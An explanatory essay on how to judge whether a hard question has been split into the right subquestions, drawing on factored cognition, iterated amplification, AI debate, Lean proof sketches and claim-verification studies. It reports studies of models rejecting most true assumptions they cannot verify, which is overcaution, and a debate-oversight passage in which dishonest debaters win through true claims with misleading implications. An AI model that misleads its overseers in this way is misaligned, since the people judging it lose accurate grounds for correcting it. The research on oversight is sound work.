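# How to judge whether a question has been split into the right subquestions

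## What a split is and what can be wrong with it

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by dividing the work among many people or machines, each of whom does one small task and sees little of the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made the idea its main project in 2018. Its *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look things up and do some arithmetic, but far too little to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. Suppose this person can hand out up to 100 tasks to equally able assistants, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Each assistant also has 100 assistants of their own. The question is how much the whole group could work out if no one in it ever thinks for more than fifteen minutes.

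The original question is called the root question. Whoever has to answer it proposes a split, which is a set of subquestions and a rule for combining their answers. Each subquestion goes to an answerer, a person or model that receives the subquestion and any context sent with it. A composition step then turns the subanswers into an answer to the root question. An answerer who finds a subquestion too hard can split it again, so that the questions form a tree.

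In the version that Ought described in a 2018 talk, every question had its own workspace, where one user could reply, take notes or ask subquestions. Each subquestion went to a different user. Objects too large to paste into a question were included as pointers that the answerer could open, so a question about why a novel's protagonist crashed the car would include a pointer to the novel. The short time limits and separate workspaces were meant to stop users from building up an understanding that was missing from the record.

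Language models now work this way too, because a model can attend to only so much text at once. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) reduces the scheme to two operations. A "call" pauses the model's current text and opens a new context that holds only the subquestion. A "return" discards the work done there and passes back only the answer. In the basic form, the context that made the call doesn't keep the wording of the subquestion. One variant does keep it, and another includes the root question in every new context.

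Yang and colleagues prove that any computable problem has a recursive split of this kind, in which each context can be exponentially smaller than a model working in a single sequence would need. Ought had similarly observed in 2018 that a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, so if it fails on some problem, it fails because people doing short tasks could not come up with the right program. However, one of Yang and colleagues' proofs simulates a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, and the recursion may be exponentially deep. A right split therefore exists for anything computable, but a critic, meaning whoever judges the split or argues against it, still has to determine whether a proposed split is right.

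Much of the interest in critics comes from a training method called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a way to train models on tasks that no person can perform or grade unaided, such as designing a transit system. A person takes a question Q and asks a subquestion Q1, which the current model answers with A1. After a fixed number of these rounds, the person writes a final answer A. The model trains on the pair (Q, A) and becomes a better assistant, so the next cycle can handle harder questions. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Beth Barnes said the model first imitates one person doing little tasks, then a tree of depth two, and eventually a very large tree.

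Only this loop determines what a good answer is. Christiano and colleagues describe the objective as implicit in how the person coordinates the copies of the model. Training keeps the question-answer pairs and discards the tree that produced them. If the person splits Q badly, the wrong A enters the training data just as a correct one would. The model learns it and, in a later round, may give it as a subanswer to a larger question. The 2018 experiments could not show how often this would happen with people, because a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, on five tasks such as finding the distance between two points in a graph.

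### The frog question

An example small enough to take apart comes from a dataset of estimation questions that Ought began to compile in 2019. (Another entry is how much all the world's beards weigh.) The question is: "How many cells are in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog?" The animal is 7 to 8 millimetres long, according to Yong (2012), in *No, wait, THIS is the world's smallest frog*. The dataset gives this split:

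- A1: the volume of an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog
- A2: the volume of a cell in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis* frog
- Aggregation: A1 / A2

Suppose, with invented figures, that the first answerer returns 50 cubic millimetres and the second returns 2,000 cubic micrometres. A cubic millimetre is a billion cubic micrometres, so dividing the first volume by the second gives 25 million cells.

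Ought trained GPT-2, an early language model, to produce splits like this one, and its predictions matched the human decomposition steps 15% of the time. That figure measures how well the model imitated people, but a different split can be just as good, and the human one can be wrong. A critic therefore needs a standard for judging the split itself.

### Four properties

A split is *sound* if its subquestions bear on the root question as claimed and the combining rule is right. It is *complete* if the subquestions leave out nothing that the root question needs. A split with both properties is *sufficient*, which means that applying the combining rule to correct subanswers gives the correct root answer. A split can be sufficient even if nobody can answer one of its subquestions, so answerability is a separate property. A subquestion is *answerable* if the answerer that receives it can give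 the correct answer with the context and ability it has.

An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose the question is how many seats a theatre has. The theatre consists of stalls, a balcony and boxes, and each answerer can walk through one part and count its seats. Asking for the three counts and adding them is a good split. If a fourth subquestion is the number of balcony seats with a restricted view, and all four answers are added, the split is unsound because it counts those seats twice, even though nothing is missing and every subquestion can be answered. If the boxes are left out instead, the split is incomplete, even though the stalls and the balcony still bear on the total and adding is still the way to combine them. Both of these splits are insufficient, because a split is sufficient exactly when it is both sound and complete.

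A split can be sufficient but useless because one of its subquestions isn't answerable. Suppose one person is asked for the number of seats in the stalls of a theatre, and a second for the number in "the rest of the house". The correct answers would add up to the right total, but the second person can't work out theirs if they have only that phrase and don't know which part the first is counting.

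The distinction between an unsound split and an incomplete one is slightly blurry. One could attribute the missing boxes to a rule that adds two numbers when it should add three. The label matters little as long as the critic finds the fault.

*A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* sets two requirements for a person splitting a question in amplification. The subquestions must determine the answer to the hard question, and each must be no harder than the current model can manage. It is easy to meet either requirement by giving up the other. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that several models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, sometimes delegated the exact original question when they had the option of dividing a long document among subagents. Answering that subquestion would answer the original, but it is just as hard, so a subagent no stronger than the model that delegated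 it is no closer to an answer. Subquestions can also be so simple that every answerer gets them right, but the answers don't settle the original question. A split that meets both requirements may exist even if the person isn't clever enough to find it. In debate, a related method in which two models argue before a human, the person at most has to recognise whether a split is valid.

Whether a subquestion can be answered also depends on who answers it. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems*, call a similar property solvability and illustrate it with a question about how much tin lowers the melting point of 100 kg of copper to 800 °C. If the first step is "Determine the melting point of tin and copper", a search agent may answer it poorly because it involves two substances at once, so Li and colleagues would send out two searches. Vague wording causes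 similar problems. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a commercial research tool whose lead agent at first sent out instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

Other lists of criteria usually also include the absence of overlap. *Decomposition-Driven Multi-Table Retrieval and Reasoning for Numerical Question Answering* (2026) requires that subquestions together cover every concept, entity and condition needed for the answer, and that no two cover the same one. Whether overlap affects correctness depends on the rule for combining the answers. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports expert grades for several methods that break a text into small claims for checking.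 One of them, FActScore, scored high on completeness and almost zero on uniqueness. If the rule is that every claim must be true, checking a claim twice doesn't change the result. If the rule is addition, a duplicate makes the total wrong, as in the theatre example. Overlap is therefore a failure of soundness when it leads to a wrong answer, and otherwise it only wastes effort.

Sufficiency is a stricter standard than amplification needs. Christiano and colleagues argue that the subanswers only have to help *at all*. If ten copies of the model do slightly better together than one does alone, the result is still worth training on. Sufficiency can also be hard to achieve. In their example, a person comparing two transit designs might ask which is more useful, what each costs and what could go wrong, but would have to weigh the answers using value judgements rather than a rule written in advance.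 A critic can still object that a consideration is missing, but showing that the answers were combined correctly is much harder than it is for a division.

### Other routes to a wrong answer

A wrong root answer does not prove that the split was bad, because the mistake may be in a subanswer or in the composition step. In the frog example, the split may ask for the volume of the frog's largest cell, in which case two correct subanswers and a correct division give a count that is too low. If the split is good, an answerer may still be wrong, for instance by returning 500 cubic millimetres for the frog's volume, which turns 25 million cells into 250 million. If the split and both subanswers are good, the composition step may still divide 50 by 2,000 without converting the units, which gives a fortieth of a cell.

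A good split can still fail because the subanswers are wrong. EleutherAI, a research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic, where the right split is always to start from the innermost bracket. Working step by step raised accuracy from 15% to 66% on the simplest expressions. With three levels of nesting, it reached only 17%, against under 2% for answering directly, and about 80% of the individual steps were wrong. GPT-3 was weak at arithmetic even compared with the models that soon followed, so the percentages are of historical interest, but an error in one subanswer still carries through to the final answer if nothing catches it.

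Composition errors are easier to mistake for bad splits. *Rethinking Decomposition* (Liao, Gill and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that use subquestions to turn a plain-language question into a database query. Human evaluators judged 96.9% of 258 subquestions valid, yet some of the final queries were wrong. One question asked for the fifteen US states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank by average bridge age and by total deck area. The ranks have to be worked out over all the states before the fifteen are picked, but the system picked the fifteen first and ranked them only against each other. The paper attributes this error to composition, since the subtasks were the right ones. A critic who saw only the subquestions would have passed them. If the split had specified ranking before selection, there would have been a rule to check the composition against.

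### What the critic has to work with

At a minimum, a critic has only the split to judge, before anyone has answered the subquestions. The scoring model that Li and colleagues trained works at this stage. It takes a subtask and a description of an agent and predicts how good the agent's response would be. This avoids the m × n calls needed to try each of m subtasks on each of n agents. However, the score is only a prediction and covers one subtask at a time, so a separate component checks whether the whole set omits or repeats anything.

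A critic who has the subanswers can redo the composition. *STaD* (2026) bases a score called coverage on this, by giving a model the intermediate steps and their answers, without the original question, and checking whether it reproduces the final answer. The model succeeded on about 99% of the problems in two datasets and 87.5% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some of the failures may have occurred because the model guessed the question wrong, so coverage is a rough guide to sufficiency. A critic with the subanswers would also notice the fortieth of a cell, but would find it harder to judge a frog of 500 cubic millimetres, because the subanswer gives the number without the reasoning behind it.

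The expanded tree contains that reasoning, down to the questions that answerers settled without further help, and lets a critic trace a wrong subanswer to its source. But the tree can be very large. One tree in Ought's experiments with human participants ran for more than two months and never reached an answer at the root. The tree may also no longer exist when someone wants to inspect it, because amplification discards it after training and a recursive model discards each answerer's working once that answerer returns an answer. An adversary, a critic rewarded for finding faults, will therefore often have to choose which small part of the tree to open.

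The tests are ordered by what each one requires. Sufficiency comes first because a critic can assess it from the split alone, by supposing every subanswer is correct and asking whether that would settle the root question. If it would not, there is little point in asking who could answer the parts. Next, the critic tests answerability by considering each subquestion separately from the answerer's position. Third, the critic looks for lost information, which is anything that was plain to whoever held the whole question but that no subquestion includes. Last, the critic measures the split's effect by running it and comparing the final answers with those obtained without it. This requires questions whose answers are already known, and a poor result may come from the split, a subanswer or the composition.

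## Testing whether the subanswers would settle the question

A critic can test whether a split is sufficient by assuming that every subanswer is correct and then looking for a case where the combining rule still gives the wrong root answer. A single such case shows that the split is insufficient.

The split in the invented frog example fails this test. Dividing a body volume of 50 cubic millimetres by a mean cell volume of 2,000 cubic micrometres gave 25 million cells. But a frog also contains blood plasma, fluid between its cells, bone mineral and half-digested food. If cells make up only 70% of the body, they fill 35 cubic millimetres and there are 17.5 million of them, so the first count was too high even though both subanswers and the division were correct.

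No other way of combining those two numbers would help. A frog that is 90% cells and a frog that is 70% cells can have the same body volume and mean cell volume, but the first has 22.5 million cells and the second 17.5 million. A split is incomplete when two possible situations agree on every subanswer but differ in the root answer, because no rule for combining the subanswers can be right in both. If the subanswers do determine the root answer but the rule gives a different one, the split is unsound. The theatre split that counts the restricted-view seats twice is unsound because the counts for the stalls, balcony and boxes already determine the total.

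The critic has to test the wording that the answerers will receive, which may not match what the proposer meant. The wording in the frog dataset is "the volume of a cell", and an answerer could reasonably give the volume of a typical one. Suppose that nine cells in ten have a volume of 1,000 cubic micrometres and the rest have 11,000. The mean is 2,000, so dividing by the typical volume of 1,000 gives 50 million cells instead of 25 million.

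The test also depends on which differences matter and which situations are possible. To the nearest power of ten, 25 million and 17.5 million are both 10 million, so someone who needs only that much precision can accept the split. A frog that was 2% cells would have only 500,000 of them, but no living frog has so small a proportion. Outside mathematics, nobody writes down all the background knowledge that rules out such cases, so a critic can always invent a strange enough exception. An objection is more useful if the critic describes a situation that could easily be real and estimates how much it would change the answer.

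### Attacking the implication in a debate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which two people debated a physics question before a human judge. In the structured format, each debater states a set of claims, the opponent may object to them, and the next round deals with only one disputed claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Dishonest debaters exploited this by making claims that were all correct but had a misleading implication, so an opponent who had to pick one claim had nothing to attack. Someone defending the figure of 25 million cells could do the same by stating the two volumes.

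The remedy was to attach one more question to every argument: "given the questions and answers provided in this round, which answer is better?" The opponent can choose this question for the next round and bring up the plasma and the bone then. Both sides take the two volumes as given and argue only about what follows from them. The question is about which answer is better because these debates compare two answers and do not try to establish that either is true. So the opponent only has to show that 17.5 million fits the two volumes better than 25 million does.

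In a debate, the proposer supplies the subanswers along with the subquestions, so a split can pass merely because its subanswers contradict each other. No situation makes them all correct, so the critic finds no counterexample. Barnes and Christiano have a rule for a related case, in which the proposer argues that A and B together rule out the opponent's answer, and the opponent is sure that A and B are not both true but can't tell which is false. Giving each a probability of 50% would misrepresent the opponent's view, because it leaves open that both are true. Under the rule, each probability assumes that the proposer's earlier answers are correct, so the opponent can give A 50% and then give B 0%, assuming A is true.

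A proposer can also pass the test without making any progress. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples from formal logic, a debater defends a false statement F by picking some other statement A and claiming both A and "A implies F". These two claims would settle F whatever A is, so the split is sufficient, but at least one of them must be false. A proposer can make any incomplete split sufficient in the same way, by adding a subquestion about whether the other answers settle the matter. This doesn't close the gap, but the proposer now has to defend the claim that the other answers are enough. Whether this helps the critic depends on how well the judge can assess that claim.

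### A rule that accepts or rejects the split

The two sides can instead agree in advance on which splits are valid. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, define a "one-step aggregator" for this purpose. Their definition covers yes-or-no questions. Write L(x) = 1 if the correct answer to question x is yes, and L(x) = 0 if it is no. A one-step aggregator M of width q is an algorithm that takes three inputs:

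- a question x
- a list of q subquestions, y = (y₁, …, y_q)
- a list of q answers, z = (z₁, …, z_q), each of them 0 or 1

The pair (x, y) is the split. M has to meet two conditions:

- M either rejects the split, in which case M(x, y, z) = ⊥ for every z, or accepts it, in which case M(x, y, z) is 0 or 1 for every z.
- If M accepts the split and every answer is correct, so that zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for all i, then M(x, y, z) = L(x).

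Acceptance therefore depends only on the question and the subquestions. The second condition, sufficiency, does not restrict what M returns when an answer is wrong. If M accepts every split in a tree and the answers at the bottom are correct, the root answer is correct, because correct answers at each level lead to correct answers at the level above.

The frog example fits this definition if the root question is yes-or-no, such as whether the frog has more than 20 million cells. Suppose the subquestions are whether its volume is at least 50 cubic millimetres and whether its mean cell volume is at most 2,000 cubic micrometres, and M returns 1 only if both answers are yes. With the figures above, both answers are yes. But if cells make up 70% of the frog's volume, the correct root answer is no, so M must not accept this split.

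If the frog were 90% cells, M could accept the same split, because the definition only requires the right result for the actual answers. The definition would even allow M to accept a true claim that rests on irrelevant true subclaims. In practice, M can't do this because it has to be a simple algorithm that is right about *every* split it accepts. It cannot look up how much of a frog is cells, so it can safely accept only splits whose validity is evident without such facts.

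Li, Xun and colleagues also require that people can easily verify that M has this property. They allow M to reject splits that are correct but hard to verify, and a debater who proposes a rejected split loses at once. The proposer therefore has to find a split that is both correct and easy to verify. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, the proposer can instead defend an unusual split by argument.

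An agreed rule can still be a bad one. In one of Li, Xun and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a statistical assumption in an AI system's social science research is justified. Each subclaim is that a particular published paper is correct and supports the assumption, and M takes a majority vote. A critic could object that researchers may never have published the studies that contradicted the assumption. The example avoids this objection by supposing that people would believe the claim if most of the papers supported it. Once everyone has accepted that standard, the critic can no longer use the test to question it. The debate protocol that uses this aggregator addresses the separate problem of finding a false subclaim among many.

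### Reproducing the answer from the steps

The coverage test in *STaD* asks a model to reproduce the final answer from only the steps and their answers, and it can run without a human judge. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the test on three datasets, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results. Coverage was 99.09% on ToT Arithmetic (questions about dates and times), 87.52% on GSM8K, and 99.31% on Math-Hard (difficult mathematics problems).

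These figures are probably too high for at least the first dataset. The test withholds the final answer, but an earlier step may contain it. One ToT question gives the hours when Brandon and Levi are free and asks how many half-hour meetings they could hold, with the answer in JSON, a data format. The split has four steps: find the times when both are free, list the possible meetings, count them, and format the count as JSON. A model given the third step's answer only has to copy it into JSON. Three of the most common combinations of steps in ToT, which account for 167 questions, end with the same formatting step.

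In a GSM8K example, by contrast, the last step requires a calculation. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest for $2 each. The second-to-last step gives nine eggs, and the model still has to multiply by the price to get $18. This may partly explain why coverage is lower on GSM8K, along with wrong guesses at the hidden question. Deleting every step whose answer equals the final one and rerunning the test would give a fairer figure.

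*STaD* includes an experiment meant to rule out leaked information. It used ToT questions that three smaller models answered correctly only after seeing some intermediate answers. When placeholders replaced those answers, accuracy fell from 100% to between 7.6% and 14.4%. The models evidently needed the values and not just the layout of the steps. But if one of the values was the final answer, replacing it would have had the same effect.

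*STaD* also filtered the splits, keeping a problem only if the model that wrote its split could answer every version of the problem in which some steps were already filled in. This left 773 of the 1,324 Math-Hard problems. If the coverage figures describe the problems that remained, they are weak evidence of how often a model's first attempt at a split is sufficient.

Even a clean version of the test would try only the actual situation. A model that received the two frog volumes would probably divide them and return 25 million. This would expose the gap if the true count were known to be 17.5 million, but not if the reference answer came from the same division. A well-informed model might also remember that a body isn't all cells, correct for that, and get the right count despite the incomplete split.

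### Proof sketches

In formal mathematics, a computer can check exactly whether the subanswers imply the answer. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. A proof sketch in Lean states some lemmas, which are intermediate results, and derives the theorem from them. It replaces each lemma's proof with the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder. If Lean accepts the sketch, the lemmas imply the theorem, though the lemmas themselves still have to be proved.

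Suppose the theorem is that n² + n is even for every natural number n. A good sketch has one lemma for even n and another for odd n, and adds that every natural number is one or the other. If the proposer forgets the odd case, Lean reports that part of the theorem remains unproved. But if the proposer replaces the lemma for odd n with a lemma that every natural number is even, Lean accepts the sketch. The theorem follows from these two lemmas, but the second is false, so nobody can complete the proof.

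Several systems that prove theorems with language models check whether the lemmas imply the theorem separately from checking the lemmas themselves. *Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) first has Lean check the proof sketch. A model then rewrites each lemma as a separate theorem, and the system counts these to make sure none is missing. Once these checks pass, proving every lemma would complete the proof of the original theorem. If the system can't prove a lemma directly, the same model checks whether it is true and correctly stated. Common faults include missing hypotheses and errors caused by Lean's treatment of natural numbers, for which 3 − 5 is 0.

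*Hilbert* does not report how many accepted sketches contain a false lemma. The nearest thing to such a count comes from Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, a system that proves that computer programs meet their specifications. Its model has to supply a proof that the lemmas L₁, …, L_k imply the goal G, and this proof has to use every lemma, which keeps out idle ones. Li, Yang and colleagues point out that a false lemma can still get through, such as one stating that a list is empty and also has a length above zero. The system therefore tries each lemma on random inputs and discards the whole split if any input refutes one. The results on three sets of programming tasks were as follows:

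| Measure | Verina | Clever | AlgoVeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting attempts in which the proof of the implication failed | 59.4% | 44.9% | 52.8% |
| Runs in which a random input refuted at least one lemma | 46.4% | 31.8% | 32.6% |

The two rows can't be added or compared directly, because a run contains many attempts. A failed proof doesn't show that the implication is false, since the model may have written a bad proof of a true implication. Testing with random inputs also misses some false lemmas. Still, in about a third to a half of the runs the model proposed at least one demonstrably false lemma, so a critic who checked only the implication would overlook a common fault.

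Far more sketches are never completed. In *TheoremForge* (Tao and Xu, 2026), a system working on 2,000 problems produced 575 sketches that Lean accepted. It proved 289 theorems, about 55 of them (19%) from a sketch, so roughly nine in ten accepted sketches led to no proof. Tao and Xu write that many were logically unsound or led to subgoals that could not be justified, but their counts don't show how many lemmas were false. The system gave up on a sketch as soon as one lemma failed, so it skipped 4,034 of the 5,763 lemmas. Some of the lemmas it tried and failed to prove may have been true but too hard for the prover.

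Lean also checks different things in different systems. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts from a "blueprint", a graph that shows which lemmas each result may rely on. At this stage Lean confirms that the statements are well formed and the graph has no loops, but not that any result follows from the lemmas beneath it. A blueprint that compiles has therefore passed a much weaker check than a sketch whose main proof compiles. A prover later tries to prove each result separately, using the lemmas listed for it and Lean's library. On 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, the first blueprint led to a complete proof for 200, and up to 16 rounds of revision raised this to 508.

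Since Lean takes care of the implication, *Seed-Prover 1.5* judges a sketch by its lemmas. In *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), a sketch is worth having if all its lemmas are valid and the hardest is strictly easier than the theorem. The second requirement excludes the trivial split whose only lemma is the theorem itself. Li, Yang and colleagues exclude it with a formula. They measure the difficulty d of a statement by counting its logical and computational operators, and score a split as

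S = v × max(1 − d̄ / d(G), 0)

Here v is 1 if the implication holds up and no random input refutes a lemma, and otherwise 0. The term d̄ is a smoothed maximum of the lemmas' difficulties. If the only lemma is G itself, d̄ equals d(G) and the score is 0. In the paper's example, the goal has 18 operators and the two lemmas have 7 and 8, so the score is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56.

### Facts that the split leaves out

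Omissions are harder to see than false statements because a critic can find a false statement by checking the split line by line, but has to think of a missing fact independently. A fluent reader may also supply the missing fact without noticing. For example, if the reader takes the volume of the frog to mean the volume of its cells, the division looks right.

Lean doesn't fill gaps in this way. *MathAdv* (2026), which compares failed and successful Lean proofs, describes attempts that take a reasonable approach but skip a required case or treat a difficult step as finished. The claim left unresolved in Lean then shows where the omission is. A plan in ordinary language gives no such signal. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a language model reviews each plan before the system turns it into a sketch, with instructions to watch for "omitted bridge lemmas between algebraic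 transformations". Naming a likely kind of omission at least gives the reviewer something specific to look for.

Without a proof checker, a critic can start by listing the facts needed to answer the root question, and only then read the split. For the frog, the list might contain the body's volume, the share of it that is cells, the mean volume of a cell, and whether gut bacteria count. The bacteria could matter more than everything else on the list, because a tenth of a cubic millimetre of them, at one cubic micrometre each, would add 100 million cells. With this list in hand, the critic can easily see that no subquestion covers the share of cells or the bacteria. Someone who reads the split first is more likely to think only about volumes, because those are what it covers.

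The list will have gaps, since the critic can only write down what comes to mind. An item that the split doesn't cover isn't always a fault. For example, another split might divide the total amount of DNA in the frog by the amount in one cell, which requires no volumes. The critic should therefore apply the original test to each uncovered item, holding the subanswers fixed and varying the item to see whether the root answer changes. An experiment in which some critics write a list first and others don't could measure how much the list improves their judgement.

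## Checking each subquestion by itself

The test for sufficiency assumes that every subanswer is correct, so the critic also has to check whether the answerers can answer each subquestion correctly. There are three common reasons why an answerer can't. The wording may depend on context that the answerer lacks, the subquestion may assume something false or undefined, or it may be too hard for this answerer. The critic can look for missing context by reading the subquestion on its own, for bad assumptions by asking what must be true for it to have an answer, and for difficulty by having the answerer attempt it several times and comparing the answers. These tests are meant to catch honest mistakes, and it is harder to catch a proposer who makes a subquestion unanswerable on purpose.

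### Reading it cold

Checking a subquestion by itself means reading it with only the context that its answerer will receive. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) describes a model that checks claims by asking and answering questions about a document. One claim is that the Tantalus monkey and the Vervet monkey both live in Ethiopia and West Africa. The model first asks, "What is the native range of the Tantalus monkey?" and then, "What about the Vervet monkey?" The second question works there because the same model writes and answers both. But a separate answerer that saw only the second question couldn't tell whether it was about range, diet or lifespan.

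A critic who already knows the root question tends to fill in such gaps without noticing. It is safer to show the subquestion to someone who hasn't seen the rest, have them restate it in their own words, and compare their version with what the proposer meant. Asking whether the subquestion is clear is a weaker test, because a phrase like "the volume of a cell" in the frog example seems clear even to readers who take it to mean different things.

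*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* automates part of this test. It trains a model to split text into subclaims, and during training a second model judges whether a reader could find the right evidence from a subclaim alone. This judgment counts for 40% of a quality score. Explicit names and references count for 30%, including necessary qualifiers such as dates and conditions for 15%, and adding nothing unsupported for 15%. The paper's guidelines for human annotators give "They acquired the company in 2022" as an unclear subclaim and "Microsoft acquired Activision Blizzard in 2022" as a clear one. Even the clear one leaves some doubt, since Microsoft announced the purchase in 2022 but completed it in 2023.

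### Asking what it assumes

Suppose an answerer has to find the average number of seats per box in a theatre that has no boxes. The average is undefined, because it would be zero seats divided by zero boxes. An answerer who feels obliged to return a number may still write 0 or guess, and the composition step will use that number.

Other bad assumptions are harder to spot. Shridhar, Macina and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Socratic Subquestions for Teaching Math Word Problems*, list errors by a model they trained to write subquestions. In one problem, John drives away from home for three hours at 60 mph, then turns back and spends four hours trying to get home. He sits in traffic for two hours, then drives at 30 mph for half an hour and at 80 mph for the rest. One of the model's subquestions was about his driving in "the remaining 2 hours", but only an hour and a half remained.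 An answerer who accepts the two hours gets 160 miles for that stretch instead of 120, which leaves John 5 miles from home instead of 45.

To apply the test, the critic lists the statements that must be true for the subquestion to have an answer, and checks each one. *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the root question is whether it is safe to cross a road shown in a photograph. One subquestion is what time the traffic light displays. For this to have an answer, the light must have a countdown, but the photograph shows only a yellow light.

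Models that carry out this test tend to reject too many true assumptions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) tested models on assumptions already known to be true or false. Without documents to consult, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of 100 false assumptions from questions about cancer, but accepted only 38 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, where it rejected 277 of 300 false assumptions and accepted 222 of 300 true ones. With web search, it still accepted only 229 of those 300 true assumptions.

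Because most questions are sound, these error rates could make most of a model's objections mistaken. Wang and colleagues found a false assumption in about 13% of 100 questions that real users had asked chatbots. Suppose that 13 of 100 subquestions are faulty and that each has one assumption to check. At its error rates on the Wikidata questions, Gemini would object to 12 of the faulty subquestions and about 23 of the sound ones, so about two-thirds of its objections would be mistaken. At its rates on the cancer questions, about five-sixths would be. The true proportion of faulty subquestions may be lower, since a proposer who has studied the problem may make fewer mistakes than a chatbot user. Wang and colleagues trace the mistaken objections to models rejecting whatever they can't verify. A critic should therefore separate assumptions it knows are false from those it can't verify.

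The answerer can't be relied on to catch bad assumptions, because models tend to object too rarely when answering a question. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) found that models left 37% to 70% of false claims unchallenged when the question presupposed them most strongly, even with reasoning switched on. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers, and found that training a model to reason made it worse at declining to answer, by 24% on average. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable, but often don't decline when it isn't.

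### Attempting it several times

A subquestion can be clear and free of bad assumptions but still too hard. If four separate attempts to estimate the frog's volume give 40, 300, 55 and 700 cubic millimetres, the answerer evidently can't estimate it reliably. Disagreement can also come from an ambiguity that the cold reading missed, so the critic should check how each attempt interpreted the question before concluding that it is too hard. If the answerer is allowed to split the subquestion again, each attempt should include that further work.

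Differing answers to versions of the same question are a useful warning that the answers may be wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from professional finance exams and questions about financial tables. They varied each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. About a third of the models' answers were wrong in the 2,378 cases that scored below 0.8, compared with about 6% in the 20,792 cases that scored 0.8 or higher.

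However, consistent cases were so common that they contained 60% of all the wrong answers. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. The problem was worst on the questions about financial tables, where 271 of 327 errors (83%) were consistent. These questions, like many subquestions, call for a number rather than a choice between options.

Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is correct, because the attempts aren't independent. They all draw on the same answerer's knowledge and misconceptions. An answerer that treats the frog as a cube with 8-millimetre sides will return about 500 cubic millimetres every time, though the figure in the example is 50. More attempts help with errors that vary at random, but not with errors the answerer makes every time.

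Better models don't necessarily reduce this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's main answer and 15 further samples all give the same wrong answer. Among models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A detector that relied on agreement between samples was excellent at finding inconsistent errors but did no better than guessing on self-consistent ones.

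A different model is a better check than another attempt by the same one. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. But two models can share a misconception. In the finance study, both models were consistently wrong on 159 of the 4,264 items they had in common. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about 45 errors of any kind. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova therefore recommend measuring how often consistent answers are wrong on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on agreement in a new field.

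Repeated attempts also can't replace a check of the assumptions, since an answerer may accept the same false assumption every time. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found a similar limit to confidence, measured as the probability a model gave its own answer. The study tested five small open models on real questions from an online forum, some of which rested on false premises. It scored each method of detecting them by how often it would rank a faulty question as more suspect than a sound one, with 0.5 being chance. Confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premises were sound scored 0.64 to 0.67 for four of them and 0.43 for the fifth. On another dataset, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones poorly.

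### How large each part should be

When a subquestion is too hard, the obvious response is to ask for smaller parts. A part that is too large keeps the original difficulty, but parts that are too small add steps, and each step is another chance of error. Suppose a split has ten steps, all ten must be right, and the answerer gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

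0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The answerer would therefore get the final answer wrong about 40% of the time, despite getting 95% of the steps right. To get the final answer right 95% of the time, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if the answerer gets a step right with probability p, dividing it into two equally difficult halves helps only if the answerer gets each half right with probability above √p. If it gets the whole step right 90% of the time, it has to get each half right more than about 95% of the time, but if it gets the whole step right 40% of the time, the threshold for each half is only about 63%. Dividing a hard step is therefore more likely to help than dividing an easy one.

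Real splits don't fit these assumptions exactly. If the ten steps all fail in the same cases, perhaps because the answerer misreads a table they all use, the overall success rate is still 95%. Some errors also do little harm. In a sum of ten estimates, for example, one that is too high may offset one that is too low.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* offers some evidence that both extremes do worse in practice. It compares methods that split a text into subclaims, check each one and combine the verdicts. It measures accuracy with macro-F1, which weights supported and unsupported texts equally.

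| Method | Average number of subclaims | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| The paper's trained model | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8% |
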